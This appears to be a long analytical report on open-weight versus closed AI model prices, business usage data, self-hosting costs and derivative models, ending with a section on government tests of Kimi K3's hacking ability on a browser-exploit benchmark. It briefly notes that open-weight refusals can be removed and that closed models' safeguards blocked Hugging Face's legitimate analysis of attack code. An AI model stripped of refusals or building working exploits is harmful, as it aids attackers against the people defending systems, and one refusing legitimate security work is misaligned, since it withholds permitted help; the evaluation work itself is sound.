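By Amazon's figures, Ergo costs half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro per input token and less than a third as much per output token, but only 20% less per solved task on AI SWE, Amazon's held-out software test. An average attempt cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi, a difference of 11%. Ergo must have used more tokens or received smaller discounts on cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Cached input makes up much of the input on long tasks, and Moonshot charges $0.20 per million tokens for it instead of $2. Ergo solved 65.4%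 of the tasks and Kimi 58.6%, so a solved task cost $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi.

People also have to check the results, and the cost of checking can matter more than the token price. On the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% of the tasks. If checking were free, choosing Opus over Ergo would save a customer money only if Opus cost less than $1.84 per attempt. If an engineer spent $5 worth of time checking each attempt, that threshold would rise to $3.36. With $20 of checking, it would rise to $7.92, more than five times what Ergo costs per attempt. A closed developer with a more reliable model can therefore charge several times the open-weight price for work that people have to check, but very little extra where software can test the answer automatically.

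This calculation probably understates the premium a developer can charge for a closed model, because it assumes that Ergo would solve every task given enough attempts. A model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason. For tasks that Opus can do and Ergo can't, the value of the work and competition from other closed models limit Anthropic's price.

### Prices from R1 to Ergo

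The first large shock came from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. It cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, the closed model it most resembled. R1 was 27 times cheaper, and its licence let any host sell it. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of market value, as investors feared AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

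Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini at $1.10 and $4.40, 63% less than its predecessor, o1-mini. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, so it is unclear whether R1 affected the price or the release date. The causes of nearly every later price cut are similarly hard to establish.

The table lists standard prices per million tokens for some leading models. The prices for K3, the GPT-5.6 models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 come from their developers or from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business. Aigazine's *Kimi K2.5 API slashes prices up to 62.5%* gives the price of K2.5, and Fried gives Ergo's. Most of the rest come from Solvimon, which checked its list on 25 November 2026.

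| Date | Model | Weights | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1 | Closed | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open | $0.95 | $4.00 |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $0.20 (was $1.00) | $1.20 (was $6.00) |
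| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $2.00 (was $2.50) | $12.00 (was $15.00) |
| 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $4.00 (was $5.00) | $20.00 (was $30.00) |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2.00 | $10.00 |
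| 25 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 25 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| 25 November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.66 (peak $1.32) | $1.98 (peak $3.96) |
| 25 November 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open | $0.70 | $2.10 |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Open | $1.00 | $3.00 |

Open-weight prices haven't fallen steadily. Moonshot AI (2025) cut the price of a fast version of K2 that November, and K2.5 was cheaper still. Moonshot then charged more for each of its next two flagships. K3 cost three times as much as K2.6 for input and almost four times as much for output. K3 is a larger and much better model, and Moonshot had more customers than it could serve, so it had little reason to charge less. Even after the cut in October, K3.1 Pro cost more than twice as much as K2.6.

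DeepSeek charges slightly more for input tokens in December 2026 than it did for R1 almost two years earlier, even outside peak hours. The newer model is far more capable, so the price of a given level of ability has still fallen a great deal. DeepSeek also charges double at peak times. When machines are scarce, the price of using an open-weight model can rise well above the cost of the electricity and chips needed for each request.

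K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all cost $2 and $10 in late November. Anthropic had charged that much for Sonnet 5 since June, before Moonshot launched K3 at $3 and $15, so in this case the open-weight developer came down to a price that a closed one had already set. Some closed models also undercut the large open ones. After its price cut in July, GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than a third as much per token as K2.6 did from Moonshot. Luna is OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model of that generation, so it presumably takes much less computing power to run.

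List prices for the top models have moved less. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for every version of Opus from 4.5 to 5, whatever open-weight developers released, and added the more expensive Fable above it. It cut the price of Opus by 20% only in September. Even after that cut, a passage that cost $5 to process with Opus 4.6 costs about $5.20 with Opus 5.5, because Claude models since Opus 4.7 divide the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, according to Solvimon.

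Some price cuts also don't show up in headline prices. Anthropic's rate card for 31 August lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50, but the price of cached input fell from $1 to $0.25. For a model that rereads the same large body of code hundreds of times during a task, this could lower the bill more than a 20% cut in the standard price. Large customers may also negotiate private discounts. If open-weight competition mainly strengthens their bargaining position, most of its effect won't appear on any price list.

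Google, by contrast, introduced Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 and scheduled a price increase to $4 and $20 on 1 December, the day Amazon released Ergo.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices

Closed developers cut prices soon after Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, and on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that these cuts came only three weeks after the models' release, when cuts often take months, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. On 10 August, Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Sonnet 5. On 21 August, OpenAI cut the price of Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, initially as a promotion lasting at least three months.

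By then, customers had begun to complain. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) quoted Matt Rogers, head of the home-appliance company Mill. He called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. A credible threat to switch can lower prices even if few customers actually switch.

OpenAI gave a different reason in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), saying it was passing on savings from more efficient models and software. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level programs that run on OpenAI's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and had run experiments that made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. Even if these savings were separate, together they would lower costs by only about 30%. The other efficiency gains, for which OpenAI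 gave no figures, would have to be very large to explain an 80% price cut. Otherwise OpenAI must have accepted a lower margin on Luna or started with a high one.

OpenAI could profit from a lower margin even without open-weight competition. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* argues that more work becomes worth doing when AI gets cheaper, so lower prices increase use, revenue and research funding. This works if demand is elastic, meaning that a price cut increases use enough to raise total revenue. After an 80% cut, use must grow to five times its previous level just to bring in the same revenue.

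Anthropic didn't explain why it kept Sonnet 5 at its introductory price and didn't answer a request for comment, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic reverses its planned Sonnet 5 price hike* attributes the decision to closed rivals, saying that xAI's Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both became cheaper in the same week. OpenAI's first cuts actually came 11 days before Anthropic's announcement, but competition among closed developers is at least as good an explanation as Kimi. OpenAI advertised Luna's new price by claiming that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of professional work at nearly 99% lower cost per task.

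Better chips and software also lower prices eventually, but developers don't have to pass the savings on. The blog post *OpenAI Doubles the Price, Cuts Own Costs 35x* reports that GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026 at twice the token price of GPT-5.4, while new Nvidia machines made each token far cheaper to produce. Its estimate of a 35-fold saving is unreliable. But if the price did double while costs fell even modestly, falling costs alone can't explain prices. Customers benefit from lower costs when they can switch to another model, and by the summer they had more alternatives, both open and closed.

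Moonshot usually sells a model before publishing its weights, which offers a rough way to separate the effect of a cheap rival from the effect of free weights. K3 was on sale for 11 days before the planned release of its weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. If the release itself pushed prices down, Moonshot's price should have fallen once other hosts could sell the same model. But K3 still cost $3 and $15 in late November, four months later, and K3.1 Pro still cost $2 and $10 three weeks after its weights came out. There is no sign of a sudden fall in either price when the weights were released, though Moonshot may have set both prices with the coming competition in mind, and outside hosts may have taken customers without Moonshot changing its list price.

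A proper study would compare closed models that had just gained a close open-weight substitute with similar closed models that had not, and would account for changes in computing costs. The price cuts of July and August don't provide that comparison because K3, the GPT-5.6 generation and several rival price cuts all arrived within about six weeks. The cuts follow the pattern theory predicts, with the largest cut on the cheapest model and the smallest changes to the top models. But competition among closed developers could produce the same pattern if they compete hardest for high-volume routine work.

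Open-weight models haven't stopped closed developers from growing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, a disappointing rise by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on OpenAI's stronger models, customers' dislike of several versions of Opus and problems with how Fable retains data, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. Apart from the seasonal dip, these causes all concern Anthropic's own products or a closed competitor. But rapid growth doesn't show that open weights had no effect on price, since a company can sell far more tokens while earning less on each.

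Anthropic describes its own position as insecure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, has to warn investors about risks to the business. One of these, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), is that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions develop and expand faster. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI. That fits the theory of pricing. If a closed developer's margin comes from being ahead, and others catch up within months, it has to keep paying for new models to keep that margin.

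### Whether free release can last

Hosts don't pay for training, so someone else must. Amazon and Nvidia can pay from their other businesses for as long as they think free models help sell cloud computing or chips. A company like Moonshot has to rely on investors and income from its own service. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, with effects on their models showing three to nine months later. K3's higher price may be an early sign that Moonshot needs to earn more from each customer, although a shortage of computing power would explain it equally well.

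Closed developers may bear some of the cost of training open-weight models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. For example, a developer can ask a closed model many thousands of questions and train a new model to answer in the same way. Amodei argues that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models, though not past them. If so, Anthropic's research spending also pays for part of the competition that lowers its prices. This raises the usual economic worry that companies will invest less in something their competitors can cheaply copy.

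The dispute is partly about which uses of distillation are legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and nobody objects, but they do object when someone secretly distils a competitor's model against its terms of service. In an open letter in July 2026, technology companies that support open weights defended distillation as a widely used method for improving and testing models, and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with misappropriation. Willison found this defence the only surprising part of the letter and noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days later, Amodei agreed with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with misappropriation, but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations.

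Rules of this kind would be hard to enforce. Amodei concedes that a company can often identify the accounts involved only after they have extracted a lot (TNW, 2026). The answers they receive look like those any other customer gets, and once a developer has them it no longer needs the account. Amodei wants governments to step in, and other proposals would use export controls.

It isn't clear how much a successful crackdown on distillation would change. Interconnects grants that distillation helps Chinese developers do well on benchmarks but calls it "not a panacea", and expects that new rules wouldn't determine how far behind open models are. Ergo offers a little support for the view that a company can get close without distillation, since Amazon says it built the infrastructure to train the model from scratch in 11 months. But Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, so its success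 is weak evidence of what a poorer developer could do alone. Each side also has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells the models that others distil and the companies behind the letter benefit from cheap open ones.

A developer can also stop releasing the weights of its best models. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, a flagship that it said rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, without releasing the weights. Alibaba has published many earlier Qwen models and also sells cloud computing, so the reasoning that explains Ergo implies that it should have released these weights too. The difference may be how good each company thinks its model is. A cloud company with a middling model has little to lose by letting others sell it and may gain attention. If the model is good enough to attract cloud customers by itself, releasing the weights would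 let rival clouds offer it too.

This suggests that free release suits companies that are behind, and that they become less willing to do it as they catch up. Near-frontier open-weight models would then keep coming only while another well-funded company was trying to catch up. In 2026 there were several, including Amazon, Nvidia and Moonshot. A developer can also compromise by delaying the release of the weights. Waiting six months, instead of Moonshot's 12 days, would give it much longer to earn money before other hosts could compete.

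Open-weight models that are already out would hold prices down for a while even if every developer stopped releasing new ones. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new users on 31 October and plans to retire them by the end of December. Solvimon warns that this will push the remaining K2 users onto K3's higher prices, but they can avoid that by leaving Moonshot, because hosts such as Doubleword can keep selling K2.6 for as long as people want it. However, a model released in 2026 is a good substitute for later models only on work it can already do. As closed models improved, their developers could charge more for work that the older open models couldn't do.

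## Usage data, surveys and company cases: which models businesses choose

Cheap open-weight models put pressure on closed developers only if businesses are willing to use them. Nobody has a complete record of which models businesses use, because closed developers keep most of their customer data private and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to tell anyone. Researchers instead rely on download counts, traffic through services that offer many models, surveys, and what companies say about themselves. In 2026, estimates of open-weight models' share from these sources ranged from under 4% to more than two thirds, depending on what was counted.

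### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches the same small model every hour therefore adds 24 downloads a day, while a bank that copies a large model once and uses it to answer millions of customers adds only one.

According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, 1.5% of the 2.96 million public model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion for 1%. Near-frontier models such as Kimi K3 account for very few downloads. One small model that helps software search text by meaning had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026,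 and 13 dated from 2022.

Small models lead in downloads partly because there are so many of them. Hugging Face (2026) cites a comparison limited to the ten most popular models in each size class, in which models with one to nine billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion.

Hugging Face also reported in March that Chinese models had received 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. This is weak evidence of Kimi's or GLM's popularity, because small Qwen models dominate the Chinese total. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models, found that six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

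Developers' own download totals need even more care. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its models had passed three billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Alibaba's figure presumably covers more kinds of model and includes downloads from other sites.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads and other usage data show the same broad trends, and Chinese developers did overtake American ones on both measures in 2025. But the leading developers differ between the two. Qwen was far ahead in downloads in early 2026, while models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi together processed 58% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand recorded on OpenRouter in January.

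### Traffic through marketplaces and gateways

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of open and closed models through one account. Its data cover the tokens models processed, so they reflect real use better than download counts do. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models handled 21% of its tokens between May and September 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the share stayed below 30%.

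Open-weight models' share then grew from roughly a third in late 2025 to more than half by July 2026, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's 2026 report. Mozilla reports that in August eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and that Chinese developers had made seven of those eight. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens processed by named models.

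Open-weight models gained share without customers abandoning closed models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. If the open-weight share rose from a third to 69% over that time, closed-model traffic grew 21-fold, from about 3.6 trillion tokens a week to 77 trillion. Agents sent 79% of the tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier. They call a model repeatedly to finish a task and reread their own work as they go, so a few customers who run busy agents on a cheap model can change the overall share substantially.

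OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical businesses. Nagle and Yue estimate that the marketplace handles about 1% or less of spending on model access, and it attracts people who want to switch between models. Many large companies buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, and Databricks, which sells data software, publish similar data from more conventional business customers. Each runs a gateway that passes a customer's requests to the chosen model. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and its later editions supply the monthly figures below, except August's, which come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Millward reports the Databricks figures.

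| Platform | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | |

Token share and spending share differ so much because open-weight tokens are cheap. The June figures imply that the average open-weight token on Vercel cost about a tenth as much as the average closed one. In July it cost about a sixth as much, so customers may have begun to choose more expensive open models, such as the newly launched K3. Because of this price gap, a closed developer can lose much of the traffic and still receive most of the spending. In June, Anthropic alone received 61% of spending with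 32% of the tokens.

When Mozilla announced its report, it claimed that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for the summer of 2025, when open models' share of tokens was a fifth. It is also a share of revenue on OpenRouter, which handles a small part of real-world AI use.

Vercel's data suggest that heavy use by a minority of customers explains much of the shift. In June, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, but these models processed 29% of all tokens. Vercel found that DeepSeek's gains over Google in July came mainly from consumer applications such as personal assistants. Vercel's token shares count only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so they omit models such as Qwen and understate open-weight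 models' total share.

The Databricks figures are probably the best evidence about ordinary companies because they cover more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). A fourfold rise in four months is hard to dismiss, even though Databricks sells access to open-weight models and advertises their popularity. However, neither gateway's data include the models its customers buy elsewhere or run themselves. Vercel and Databricks also calculate spending from list prices. If closed developers give large customers bigger discounts than open-weight hosts do, closed models' real share of spending is lower than these data suggest.

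### What buyers and companies report

Surveys can reach companies that self-host, but most count users without measuring how much each one uses the models. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 for the *Mozilla Report* (Carey). Of those developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. A developer who tried a small open model for an afternoon could count the same as one whose company relies on K3.

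In Mozilla's survey, open models went from trial to production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27% of respondents mentioned the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. However, the respondents were developers, and someone else often chooses their company's supplier.

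Surveys of executives usually come from companies with something to sell. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 59% of senior executives said AI spending had significantly exceeded their expectations or budgets, by an average of 24%. Capgemini concluded that unexpected costs are pushing companies towards cheaper models, including open-weight ones, but a company can also save by moving to a cheaper closed model. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts company spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the size of the market a year earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its findings about which developers companies prefer need checking against usage data.

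Individual companies give more detail about why they choose a model. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as very good, fast and cheap. Airbnb's customer-service agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, and the company credited the agent with a 15% fall in the number of people who needed human help. Because that figure measures the effect of the whole agent, we can't use it to work out how much Qwen contributed or saved.

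Few companies spread their work widely across models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work for Microsoft and one for Amazon, found in data from Microsoft's cloud that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. Their use of the other models looks more like trying out alternatives than assigning each job to the cheapest suitable model.

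Rising AI bills have since given companies more reason to use cheaper open models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that customers were moving towards cheaper open models. Amazon has a financial interest in this claim because it earns money from hosting those models, but the gateway data support his account.

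### The savings companies pass up

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers lose by staying with closed models. For each closed model in use on OpenRouter during each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. When they found one, they calculated what customers would have paid if they had moved all their use to it.

Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2, but customers used it far more. Switching to substitute models would have cut total spending by a median of 71%, with estimates ranging from 57% to 80% across four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the substitute.

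Nagle and Yue estimated forgone savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market by multiplying that median by an estimated $35.1 billion of spending on model access in 2025. The spending estimate is extrapolated from a Menlo Ventures survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Using other estimates of market size and of the percentage saved, forgone savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

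Nagle and Yue think their estimate of underuse is conservative, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try open models. But several of their assumptions make the savings look too large. They judge quality by benchmark scores, and closed models tend to do relatively better on private tests and long tasks. They compare token prices, not the cost of a finished task. They also leave out the cost of switching and hold prices fixed, although closed developers would probably cut theirs if most of their customers began to leave.

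Nagle and Yue also point out that customers could have gotten some of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. They also estimated the added expense if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model at least as good. Across the whole market, those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more; many already had a fairly cheap closed alternative.

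The study is more convincing as evidence that customers care about things other than price and benchmark scores. After adjusting for both, Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. They don't claim that openness caused the difference, and the result wasn't statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

Demirer and colleagues found similarly weak responses to price across hosts that sell the same model. In the short run, when a host cut its price by 1%, use of the model through that host rose by only slightly more than 1%. Textbook price theory predicts a much larger shift when the weights are identical. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and many customers probably don't check prices every day.

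Nagle and Yue suggest that companies that stay with closed models may have good reasons that the data don't capture, or may be mistaken or poorly informed. Nagle gives Eastwood an example of each in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Some companies build and refine whole systems around a particular closed model, so switching is expensive at first even if it saves money later. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public.

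The growth of open-weight traffic in 2026 suggests that some of these obstacles were temporary. But open-weight models also improved a lot that year, so the growth can't show how many companies were making a mistake in 2025.

### When self-hosting pays

A company that rents machines to run an open model breaks even when

tokens per month (in millions) = monthly hardware cost ÷ saving per million tokens.

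The saving is the price the company would otherwise pay someone else per million tokens.

Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. A machine with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. If each chip rents for an illustrative $4 an hour, the machine costs $23,360 a month. The break-even volume rises or falls in proportion to the rent.

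Suppose also that the company uses nine input tokens for every output token. Amazon would charge $1.20 per million tokens to run Ergo at list prices, so the company breaks even at about 19.5 billion tokens a month. That is roughly a million tokens per working day for each of 1,000 engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $5.60 per million tokens at list price, which lowers the break-even volume to 4.2 billion tokens a month.

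The next table shows how the cost per token depends on how heavily the machine is used. It assumes the machine can process 20,000 tokens a second at full load. Real speeds vary a lot with the chips, software and request length.

| Share of capacity in use | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens | Cheaper than Amazon's Ergo service ($1.20)? | Cheaper than Opus 5.5 ($5.60)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
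| 100% | 52.6 billion | $0.44 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 26.3 billion | $0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 13.1 billion | $1.78 | No | Yes |
| 10% | 5.3 billion | $4.44 | No | Yes |
| 5% | 2.6 billion | $8.89 | No | No |

Self-hosting is cheaper than Amazon's service only if the company uses more than 37% of the machine's capacity. Staff who work eight hours a day, five days a week, can keep it busy at most 24% of the time, so the company would also need agents or other jobs that run overnight. If the company spends another $15,000 a month on an engineer to look after the system, the break-even point rises to 61%.

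The comparison with Opus overstates the savings from self-hosting. A company that is happy with Ergo's quality can buy the model from Amazon and save $4.40 of the $5.60 without renting any machines. Self-hosting at full load would save only another 76 cents.

Larger models cost more to self-host. NeuronFeed reports that K3 needs at least eight machines with eight chips each, which would cost about $187,000 a month at the same rent. Compared with paying K3's hosted price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the company would break even at about 44 billion tokens a month.

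Small models can be much cheaper to run because they fit on hardware that people need anyway. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), part of a research programme that Nvidia supports, says a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory can run a coding model with 30 billion weights at a usable speed. The American IT company Presidio is testing this. It told Millward that it was starting by giving more powerful laptops to about 50 of the engineers who use the most tokens, so they could run small models locally. Presidio hasn't announced any savings yet.

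### Reasons other than price

For most companies, cost alone is a poor reason to self-host. Privacy, customisation and continuity are often better reasons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within four days Vercel's customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. On 12 June an American export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. Vercel customers who had built on Fable had to use something else for more than two weeks. A downloaded model would have kept working, although a government could also order hosts to stop selling access to an open-weight model.

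Some companies need a model that won't refuse legitimate work. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse code from an attack on its own systems, closed models' safeguards blocked the task. The company finished the analysis with a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to The AI Wire.

The transparency of open-weight models is a weaker advantage than many buyers may think. Vogels told Nolan that customers want to know what data went into a model, especially in healthcare and government, but most open-weight developers don't fully disclose it.

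Closed developers offer other things that companies value. AI World thinks businesses increasingly pay extra for reliability, good handling of long documents and indemnification, which is a promise to cover certain legal claims. Mozilla reports that when asked to find several facts in a million-token text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Mozilla adds that closed services come with security certification and privacy terms that a self-hosting company must arrange for itself. Amazon likewise makes customers who self-host or retrain Ergo responsible for testing and safeguarding it.

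Other companies can supply some of this support for a fee. Deloitte started a practice in September 2026 to build applications with open-weight models, and Databricks offers K3 inside the same controlled environment as closed American models. If more large companies buy open models this way, support and compliance will become weaker reasons to stay with closed ones.

People who worry about Chinese models often confuse who trained a model with who runs it. If an American host runs Kimi on its own machines, customers' requests go to that host, and Moonshot, which trained the model, doesn't need to see them. Nagle and Yue talked with companies and found that many didn't understand this distinction. But any political bias or hidden flaw in the weights would remain wherever the model runs.

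Amazon says that customers who asked for an American open model were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter shows that many developers don't share these concerns, or think the low price outweighs them. A bank or a government contractor may decide differently.

### What a product is built on

Companies and hobbyists have made hundreds of thousands of derivatives of open-weight models. In its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 82,506 of Google's and fewer than 60,000 of Meta's. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

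The totals depend heavily on the counting rules. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, but over 200,000 when it included every model that uploaders had tagged with Qwen's name. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged for personal computers. By their count, Qwen was the base of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta's models.

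Most of this activity seems to involve models far below the frontier. Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, has been trained further to make more than 1,700 public versions, the most of any model in AI World's ranking. People also modify large models, but few can afford to retrain one with a trillion weights, and compressing one is easier. The AI Wire reports that models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights are now available in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary hardware. Outsiders make most of these files. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models.

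According to The AI Wire, most American open-weight releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were derivatives of Chinese models. So a customer who picks a model because an American company published it may be using weights that a Chinese company trained.

Researchers trace a derivative's ancestry through a tag on its Hugging Face page that names the base model. This works only if the uploader fills in the tag correctly, and it can't cover models that companies keep private. According to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of an interview with Ali Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, he said that American start-ups widely turn Chinese open models into products with American branding and rarely discuss it publicly, but he didn't say how many do so.

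In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming the model it had started from. After a user found signs that this was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor confirmed it and admitted that it should have said so at the start. Cursor said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model, and its own training for the rest. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement.

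Cursor's customers learned that its product used Kimi K2.5 because someone happened to notice. A rule requiring products to name the model they use, like the one in the original Kimi K2's licence, would help, but smaller products would be exempt, and many open licences have no such condition. A business that wants to avoid Chinese models, or that hears of a flaw in Kimi K2.5, usually has to ask each supplier which model its product uses and trust the answer.

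## Safety tests by governments and independent evaluators

Most companies that build on an open-weight model cannot test it for dangerous abilities, so they rely on government institutes, non-profits and security firms, which have examined several Chinese models since late 2025. These testers measure how well a model can do something harmful, such as break into a network, and how readily it agrees to help. People often confuse the two. Ability matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its refusals.

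### Kimi K3, four days before its weights

The British and American testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, for the hacking part of their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3. In each of its 41 tasks, a model gets a flawed copy of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns partial credit at up to 16 milestones. Early milestones include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

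The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 earned 32.2% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3's credit came entirely from the earlier milestones. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so on an average of 20. This difference matters more to defenders than the gap in credit, because hijacking a browser can lead to the loss of a company's data, whereas crashing it is a nuisance. But 41 tasks are too few to prove that K3 can't achieve code execution. A model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all 41.

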